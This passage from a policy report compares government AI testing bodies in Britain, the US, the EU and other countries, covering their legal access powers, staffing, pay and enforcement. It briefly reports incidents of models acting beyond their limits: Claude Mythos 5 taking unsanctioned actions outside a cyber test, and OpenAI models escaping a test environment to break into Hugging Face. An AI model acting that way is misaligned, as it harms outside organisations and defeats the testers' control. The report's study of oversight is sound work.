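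The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. Davies says that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the fixes have not solved the general problem. But each fix makes a known attack harder, and the developer gets free expert help.

The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, in which models took actions outside the exercise, also affected the developer, though the test seems to have come after the model's launch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, with its cyber safeguards off. UK AISI counted ten such runs out of 122 across seven models, so the other six models accounted for one of the other 79 runs. The difference suggests something particular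 to Mythos 5, although the institute's faulty instructions and open internet connection contributed.

Anthropic investigated and published its account on 23 October, alongside an independent report from the institute. The company had already changed its view of the risk in its *System Card* (2026) for its next models, dated 1 September, which rated the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about cyber evaluations. Those disclosures covered Anthropic's own incidents and presumably the British one, so the institute deserves only part of the credit. UK AISI also changed its cyber tests, which no longer allow internet access by default.

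### Why companies agree

Companies were cooperating with the institute before it took its present name. The idea for it came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them, an admission that made it hard for them to refuse to let his officials examine their models.

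Companies also benefit from taking part. UK AISI's staff know about attack methods that no company can learn from public sources, and a favourable result from a government tester is more convincing than a developer's own safety document. Companies may also hope to persuade ministers that a law is unnecessary. Google DeepMind extended its arrangement in December 2025 with a new agreement on joint research.

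Like CAISI, the institute cannot punish companies, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. Both sides have a reason to be helpful, but only the company can end the institute's access, which it can do if the relationship goes badly.

### When a company does not submit a model

No law requires a developer to tell Parliament or the public that it has withheld a model from UK AISI, and the institute has no statutory duty to report a refusal. Members of Parliament can question ministers about a refusal, but only if they know it happened.

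On 1 September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available for general use, while Mythos, which has weaker restrictions on biology and hacking, is available only to vetted users. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported the same news that day. The British public learned of this from the press, eight days after the date on the system card.

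The institute would particularly have wanted to see this model. Anthropic described the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released, and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Some outside testing still took place. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined how far the model could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. But those findings are of little use to a British official assessing the risk of an attack on a hospital network.

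UK AISI could still have opened an account and tested Fable 5.1 like any customer. Fable's safeguards allow the model to look for flaws in source code, so the institute could have measured part of its hacking ability. But they block many other cyber requests, so the institute could not have found out what the model could do for a vetted user or for someone who had defeated the safeguards.

### The White House request

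Anthropic gave a partial explanation in its announcement. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to bring in other partners. This suggested that the government had some part in deciding who got the model.

Politico published a fuller account on 24 September. Its reporters Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had also helped to halt CAISI's public reports. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

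A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, also gives this reason. The official's second reason was that "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

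That last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic had apparently never excluded the institute from pre-release testing before Mythos 5.1. The policy may have existed earlier without being enforced, or American testers may have gone first without causing a delay that outsiders noticed. The official may also have been presenting a new rule as an old one.

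The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous, whoever has it, until the software's owners fix them, and each extra tester increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. But Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States and uses much of the same software. If UK AISI found a flaw in that software during the waiting period, American users would benefit too.

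Neither company publicly explained its position. Stan notes that Anthropic gave no comment to Politico and OpenAI gave none to Bloomberg. The White House did not answer either outlet's questions, though one of its officials had spoken to Politico anonymously. De Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. In Politico's view, Anthropic appeared to have complied.

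It is less certain which other models the request affected. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company confirmed it to him, and he relies on Politico's report of the request. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only clearly documented case.

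News reports also disagree about how forceful the White House was. Politico reported a request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that the White House ordered the companies to stop sharing, which prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher dates the order to September. Anthropic's system card is dated 1 September, so the company must either have received the instruction by that day or have held the model back before the formal order.

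Companies would have taken a polite request from this White House seriously in any case, because the June export-control order had kept Fable 5 from foreign nationals. Most of UK AISI's testers are foreign nationals to the US. A company that refused to wait would have risked the government using the same power again.

The White House reversed its decision within weeks. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access, a story The Straits Times also carried in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, summarising the Telegraph story, credits private lobbying by Narayan and says the decision restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

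The disruption had lasted about six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1. Britain had no legal power to end it, so ministers negotiated a reversal, on terms that neither government has explained. The reversal allows companies to share models but does not require them to, and the White House could presumably repeat its request for the next model. Executive Order 14409 still lets a developer offer its model to American agencies for up to 30 days, and a developer with a launch date to meet may think it has no time to offer the model to Britain as well.

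### The case for compulsory access

Sunak, who created the institute on a voluntary basis, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Narayan said much the same in October about leaving the leading developers to regulate themselves. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a system in which the companies decide who evaluates their models and when.

In both Britain and the United States, voluntary testing is weakest when a company expects a bad result or is racing to release a model. UK AISI's record of cooperation provides little evidence of how a company would behave in those situations, because it consists of tests that companies agreed to.

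A law giving the institute a right of access could also set the terms, such as a version without safeguards, enough time to run its evaluations, and answers to written questions about training and internal tests. The institute must now negotiate for these, and a developer can technically keep a voluntary promise by supplying a heavily restricted model a few days before launch. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a law could have guaranteed them more time.

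Narayan's October speech supports this case, perhaps more than he intended. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate of four people to enforce them. With AI, Britain has taken the opposite order, and has more than 100 technical experts but no law for them to enforce. The factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter mills, whereas UK AISI staff have no legal right to enter data centres.

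### What compulsion could cost

The main objection is that a company can obey a law without being helpful. A statute can compel a company to hand over a model, but it is much less effective at making an engineer mention that the model performs better with a different tool, or that an odd result in last week's internal test deserves a closer look. Testers need such details to elicit the model's full capabilities. Without them, they may report that a dangerous model is harmless, even though the company has complied with the law.

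A company facing a penalty would also involve its lawyers. Researchers' informal conversations would become written requests and carefully limited answers. The red team's quick cycle of attack, repair and retest could slow, because a company that admits a fault to an enforcement body may be creating evidence against itself. UK AISI's staff took pay cuts to do research, and some might leave rather than become inspectors.

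British law also has a limited reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the United Kingdom, and developers would probably accept this for a large enough market. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule tied to sales in Britain would not have covered it. Such a rule might have covered Fable 5.1, and careful drafting could extend the duty to every version of the same underlying model. Even then, a company could respond by delaying its release in Britain or not releasing there at all.

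A statute would also have left the dispute with Washington unresolved, because Anthropic would have faced a British law requiring access and an American government asking it to wait. A legal duty might have strengthened the company's position by letting it tell the White House that it had no choice. It might equally have provoked an export-control order, which would have taken precedence in practice for a company based in San Francisco. In this case Narayan's lobbying succeeded within weeks, and a court could hardly have acted faster.

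A law that covered model weights would also create a security problem. Irving told The Guardian, as quoted by Butcher, that AI companies cannot prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. Copies on government computers would give thieves another target. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving testers access on the company's premises or through its servers, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but the government would then depend on the company to run the test properly.

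The goodwill argument also has a weakness, because goodwill can improve a test but cannot ensure that one takes place. Anthropic had a long record of cooperation with the institute, and there is no sign that relations had broken down, but access stopped in September because another government intervened. Legal compulsion would guarantee a test of some kind, though not necessarily a good one.

This makes a reserve power more attractive than a general duty to submit every model. Companies and the institute would continue to agree terms. If a developer refused access, or offered too little time for a proper evaluation, a minister could order access to a model available in Britain. A separate regulator could impose any penalty, so that UK AISI's researchers would not have to investigate companies whose help they also need. The power might rarely be used, because both sides would negotiate knowing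 that it existed.

A smaller reform would address the secrecy by requiring developers to state, when they release a frontier model in Britain, whether UK AISI tested it beforehand, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Developers would not have to hand anything over, and the rule would have made the Mythos 5.1 gap public on 1 September. The institute could publish a list of this information itself without legislation. But listing a company as having refused might offend it, and the institute has a reason to avoid that because it relies on companies' invitations.

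## The EU AI Office: statutory power and the staff to use it

The EU AI Office can require a company to hand over documents or open a model to testing, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine a company that refuses. CAISI and UK AISI have no such powers. The EU powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when the Office had about 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety unit.

### Who has to comply

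The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each one must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

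Most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. The Act requires providers to notify the Office when they expect a model in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Under the code, signatories also send a report on the model's tests and safeguards by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if they are acting in good faith. The Office therefore receives paperwork on most frontier models without having to investigate. But companies don't need its approval to launch a model, and the reports don't give it access to models before deployment.

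The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the four articles that contain the powers over general-purpose models, but the amendments gave the Office more to do. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so it would supervise a company's own chatbot as well as the model behind it. The Office also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it received some of the powers of national product inspectors for this work.

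### The four powers

| Article | What the Commission or its AI Office can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The information must be necessary for assessing compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | The Office must consult the AI Board, and either lack sufficient information on compliance or be investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request changes, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; some measures require an evaluation first |
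| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have a chance to respond |

An information request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for anything false or missing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the basis for the Office's other powers, since the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about how companies trained their models and what the models can do.

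The Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger at EU level, and the European Commission's *Article 92* does not require it to request information first. In either case, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of national government representatives, but the Board has no veto.

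The wording on measures is more restrictive. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request steps to comply with the rules on documentation, copyright and legal representatives in the EU. It can also request steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Office therefore cannot use this power over systemic risks unless it can carry out evaluations. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition, although a company would surely argue that a recall without an evaluation is neither necessary nor appropriate.

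Fines are easier to justify when a company refuses to cooperate. The European Commission's *Article 101* makes it an offence to ignore an information request, give misleading answers, withhold access to a model or fail to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would let the Commission charge for each day of a refusal, but it sets no rate for them.

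The Commission compels compliance mainly through financial pressure. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it needs help from national authorities to use physical coercion. It cannot send its own officers into a data centre in California to copy a model.

### How far access can go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, interfaces for sending requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during use. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have.

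This is white-box access, which goes well beyond anything NIST has described for closed American models. A company must also remove technical limits that would "materially impede" an evaluation. That should rule out low query caps, and probably safety filters that hide a dangerous ability. The regulation does not mention helpful-only models, but a company whose engineers already use one would find it hard to withhold it from the Commission.

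The Commission can also require the company to stop logging the testers' work, so that the company cannot see which tasks they chose.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests on its behalf. The easiest to appoint are members of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent specialists. The Commission announced their two-year appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). To appoint other experts, it can use a standing list, an open call or a procurement contract. The panel can also send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, or ask it to obtain information from a company.

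Independence rules could make it harder for the Commission to use the best-qualified experts. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, though it has some room for judgement in how it weighs such contracts. The rule is sensible, but the private groups with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers.

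### How a compelled evaluation would proceed

Suppose a European software company complains that a model it builds on can help users break into hospital networks. The Office might begin with a "structured dialogue", an optional discussion of the developer's internal tests and safeguards. If the developer's answers were unsatisfactory, the case could follow the timetable below. In it, the developer delays where it can but never refuses outright. Only the 21 days for replying to preliminary findings is a fixed minimum, and the other lengths are assumptions.

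| Weeks | Step | How the company could delay or contest it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The Office requests information and receives a reply | Ask for more time; send vague or very long answers |
| 7–9 | The Office consults the Board, chooses experts and prepares an access decision | Question an expert's independence |
| 10–12 | The company provides access | Ask for more time; go to court; supply a restricted version |
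| 13–18 | Testers run cyber, biological and chemical evaluations | Offer no practical help with the model |
| 19–22 | The Office writes its findings and the Commission requests measures | Dispute the method; offer commitments |
| 23–30 | The Commission opens proceedings, sends preliminary findings and waits for a reply | Ask for an extension; argue over confidential documents |
| 31–38 | The Commission decides whether to impose a fine | Challenge the fine at the Court of Justice |

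On these assumptions, the case takes nearly nine months. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and early December 2026, so the model under investigation could be two versions old by the time of a decision. The law allows the Office to skip the information request when it is investigating a systemic risk, which could save about six weeks.

Most of the company's objections would not stop the case. It can object to an expert, but the Commission ends the appointment on those grounds only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria. Suing in the EU courts does not by itself suspend a decision, so the company would have to persuade a judge to suspend it. Nor could the company wait for the case to expire, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to ten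 years in total, plus any time the matter spends in court.

A company may be able to obstruct an evaluation most effectively by supplying a restricted version of the model, with a working interface but without the tools or settings that bring out its best performance. That would probably breach the regulation, but the Office would need testers skilled enough to notice.

If the tests confirmed the danger, the company could offer to strengthen its safeguards, and the Commission could make that promise legally binding, which might end the case. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show an infringement, such as a failure to assess the risk properly, and not just a dangerous test result. It would send the company its preliminary findings, and the company could reply in up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts could read the Commission's file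 under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The implementing regulation has a quicker procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This might take days instead of months. However, neither Article 92 nor Article 93 mentions interim measures, so a company could argue in court that the Commission gave itself a new power in a regulation meant to set out procedures.

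### The staff

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff across six teams, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other counts are close. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two enforcement units at a combined 71.

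The European Commission lists technology specialists, lawyers, administrators and policy specialists among the Office's staff but gives no figure for each group, so the number of people who can test a model is hard to establish. Even if everyone in the safety unit were a technical specialist, the unit would have well under half as many as UK AISI.

If half of the safety unit ran tests for 220 days a year, as the earlier estimate for CAISI assumed, it could staff about 28 large cyber evaluations of the size estimated earlier, or enough work to test nine models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A compelled evaluation would probably take longer, since the Office would have to document every step well enough to defend it in court. If that doubled the work, the unit could test four or five models a year. The true figure is probably lower, because its staff also have to read company reports,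 hold compliance talks and answer questions from other parts of the Commission.

More staff should arrive in 2027. According to Soares, the 38 new posts were only a Commission proposal and depend on the 2027 EU budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report (McNeil, 2026), describes the EU as expanding the Office by that number. The Commission has since advertised about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units, with applications closing on 8 September, according to Forkast. If all these posts went to enforcement staff, the two units would grow by more than half.

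The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice proposed a much larger staff, with 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the unit with METR, a private evaluator whose 30 staff concentrate mainly on the risks of AI agents. The Office's unit is only slightly larger and has to cover every systemic risk.

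### Pay

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical jobs, converted into US dollars. The figures for the Office, UK AISI and AI companies are for senior roles.

| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Brussels | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI, London | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

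The lowest UK AISI salary in this comparison is higher than the highest salary at the Office. The paper takes the Office's figures from the Commission's official salary grades, and UK AISI's from civil service pay bands and job advertisements. The company figures are less reliable because they come from salaries self-reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, mostly for jobs in London, Dublin and Munich. They also leave out company shares, which would widen the gap.

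Comparing base pay also exaggerates the Office's disadvantage. EU staff generally pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move to Belgium receive an expatriation allowance. The difference between a Brussels and a London salary is therefore smaller after tax. Even so, few engineers would choose the Office over METR, and fewer still over Anthropic, unless public service mattered more to them than pay.

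The Office pays competitively for other professions. UK AISI offers policy staff $49,000 to $74,000 and lawyers $58,000 to $101,000, while the Office offers both $52,000 to $109,000, the same range it offers engineers. This pay structure suits a regulator that mainly reads documents and writes decisions, but it is badly suited to hiring people who can get a model to show its full hacking ability.

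Raising the pay of all 38 people in the safety unit from $109,000 to the British level of $175,000 would add only about $2.5 million a year before overheads, but the Office must follow the Commission's general rules on pay and employment. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities, which have delayed even the appointment of managers.

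### Money, contracts and computing

The Office's annual budget is hard to isolate because the Office is part of a larger Commission department. The €46.5 million that Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 was set-up funding. A rough upper estimate of the safety unit's staff costs is $5.4 million a year, assuming all 38 people earn $109,000 and overheads add 30%. On the same assumptions, a unit of 100 would cost about $14 million, roughly a sixth of UK AISI's whole budget.

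The implementing regulation also lets the Commission appoint outside evaluators through a procurement procedure to do some of the Office's work. Contractors are easier to hire than officials and can charge market rates. Outsourcing reduces the need for technical staff, but the Office still needs some to specify the tests, judge the results and defend them against the developer. By the time enforcement began, the Commission had also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whose work includes testing and evaluation.

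Gardhouse and colleagues find the Office's computing plans unclear. The Act does not specify where the Office would get the hardware for large evaluations, whereas UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. Renting from a commercial cloud provider could be risky if, for example, the work involved stolen-credential attacks or the weights of an unreleased model. Some cloud providers also sell their own frontier models.

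The implementing regulation partly solves this problem for closed models. An access decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the interface, so the company must run the model on its own chips fast enough for the tests. The regulation does not specify who pays for the tokens. At the prices used earlier, the tokens would be a minor expense for most tests, and even a billion-token evaluation would cost about $437,000. Hosting a copy of the weights would be much more demanding, because the Office would need powerful hardware and enough security to prevent theft.

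### The record since August

Before August the Office relied mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss the company's tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers as an option if talks are not sufficient. In March an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

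The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers and has seen the process directly. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple request" without penalty. The AI Act makes no such exception, so ignoring one of these letters would be a considerable risk.

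Two security failures over the summer made the requests more urgent. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

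The Commission became firmer in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to the German AI site KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these letters were among those of 24 August.

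The companies' answers are not public. By early December the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation, compulsory measure or fine involving a general-purpose model provider. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, especially one following the procedure described above. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's political family, has already said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

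Whether the Act covers the summer's incidents is seriously disputed. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other systems. Uuk's summary of a New York Times article places the Hugging Face breach in a "murky area" for this reason. The exemption seems weaker for a model that customers can already use. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duty to manage the model's risks continued during later tests.

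### Models that Europe did not get

Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 model that most worried governments, was not generally available in Europe. UK AISI tested it in April, and Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. ENISA advises the Commission but does not enforce the AI Act. Virkkunen said at the time that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the Office gained its full powers in August.

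Within a month of that promise, on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. There is no public sign that the AI Office received the model or demanded it, and the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

The Office might have had no right to it. A company that never offers a model in Europe has generally not placed it on the EU market, so the Act may not apply. A British access law would face the same difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act also covers models whose output is used in the EU. If an American bank used Mythos 5.1 to check software for its Frankfurt branch, the Commission might have an argument, though not a strong one.

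A better argument starts from Fable 5.1, the version of the same model that Anthropic released for general use that day. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a "model", not just to the product a company sells. If Fable 5.1 was on sale in the EU, the Commission could ask to test it without its safeguards and so learn much of what Mythos 5.1 could do.

Such a demand, like a British access law, would have conflicted with the White House's request that American testers go first. But European law gives the Commission some bargaining power, which British ministers lacked.

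### Whether legal power is empty without staff

The case against the Office is strongest where it needs to judge a model for itself. Without testers, it cannot meet the condition for ordering a company to reduce a systemic risk, or tell a thorough safety report from a merely long one. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access alone would not solve the second problem, because developers decide what counts as "safe", which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that companies would have to explain. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies to watch developers make these decisions, but the EU would still have to find qualified people for those teams.

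But the Office can use much of its power with few engineers. A lawyer can establish that a company missed a deadline, left a question unanswered or refused to give access to a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover for any of these, without proving that the model was dangerous. A company deciding whether to cooperate will compare that fine with the inconvenience of sending documents. If it believes the Office would impose a fine, it has reason to comply even if the Office has never fined anyone.

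Events so far give this argument limited support. Large developers were slow to share information in March, when the Office could not punish them, and in August it could send letters that they had to answer. The power to fine will have had an effect before the Office first uses it if the answers are full and useful. If they are late or evasive and the Office does nothing, companies will learn that they can ignore the next letter too. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants strong enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months are "likely to set the tone for years".

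The threat also has to be politically credible. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different EU law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The Commission had still imposed the fine, which should make OpenAI and Anthropic take its threats seriously. But according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical damage. A company might reasonably expect them to avoid a second dispute with Trump.

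The AI Office and UK AISI could help each other, since the Office can legally demand access to a model and UK AISI has more people who know how to test one. The implementing regulation allows outside experts, but they would have to meet the Act's independence and confidentiality rules. UK AISI also might not want to risk its good relations with developers by helping to build a case against one of them.

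Touzet thinks the Office should concentrate its limited enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, and the Office could start with a single model. About 19 testers could run the three large evaluations in five weeks if the developer supplied the computing power. The results might only confirm what the company had already reported, but after completing one compelled evaluation, the Office could much more easily threaten another.

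## Smaller national institutes and their joint tests

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and India also have government AI institutes. None of the six received Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026, so their officials had to rely on the British results.

Current staff numbers are missing for all six, so as a rough substitute the table gives the number of people each country contributed to a 2025 joint test of AI agents. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) estimated these numbers in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* from the order of names on the published report. Contributors are not always employees of an institute. For an earlier joint test, Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

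| Country | Host | Legal basis | Latest known budget | Staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Unknown | Unknown; 3 contributors | Unknown |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Unknown | Unknown; 7 contributors | No right known; agreements unknown |
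| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government decision | Unknown | Unknown; 12 contributors | Unknown |
| Canada | Federal industry department | Government decision | C$50 million over five years, proposed in 2024 | Unknown; 9 contributors | Unknown |
| Australia | Federal industry department | Government decision | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Unknown; 14 contributors | Unknown |
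| India | IndiaAI Mission, with partner universities | Government decision | Unknown | Unknown; took no part | Unknown |

If Canada spends its money evenly, it has about C$10 million a year, or roughly $7 million. UK AISI has about $88 million.

### What South Korea's law grants

South Korea's institute is the only one in the table with a statutory basis. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the body an "AI safety research institute". The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the institute had already opened in November 2024, so the Act gave legal standing to an existing body.

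The institute's legal basis is Article 12 of the Act, which calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that analyses safety risks and works with other countries. A minister therefore cannot remove that basis by announcement, whereas a US commerce secretary could close CAISI that way. But the word "designate" may allow the minister to give the job to a different organisation. *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), on the government website Smart City Korea, describes the institute as a specialised body for protecting people's lives, health and property from the dangers of AI.

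Published accounts of Article 12 mention no right to demand a model's weights or to test a model before release. The Act gives enforcement powers to the government, not the institute. Companies can face fines for refusing government inspections or disobeying orders to correct a violation, according to a law firm's guide, Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny sum for a frontier developer, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. The ministry has also promised companies a year's grace, so it could not impose the first fines before about January 2027.

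The institute's authority over released products is also uncertain. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test deployed systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings, which suggests that the article does not clearly allow this already. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the law in broader terms, as the foundation for an institute that will oversee safety assessments. The two accounts are compatible, because the institute can test a public product as any customer could, even if it cannot make the company help.

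An amendment to the Act was due to take effect on 21 July 2026, along with a revised decree. The decree covers public procurement, support for start-ups and vulnerable groups, and the creation of AI research institutes, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). MLex's summary does not mention access to models. South Korea has thus made its institute more permanent while leaving its testers dependent on companies' consent, which is roughly what H.R. 9363 would do in the United States.

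### The network and its three tests

Five of the six countries, all except India, also work through an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes, but none of it was for a shared testing facility (NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*).

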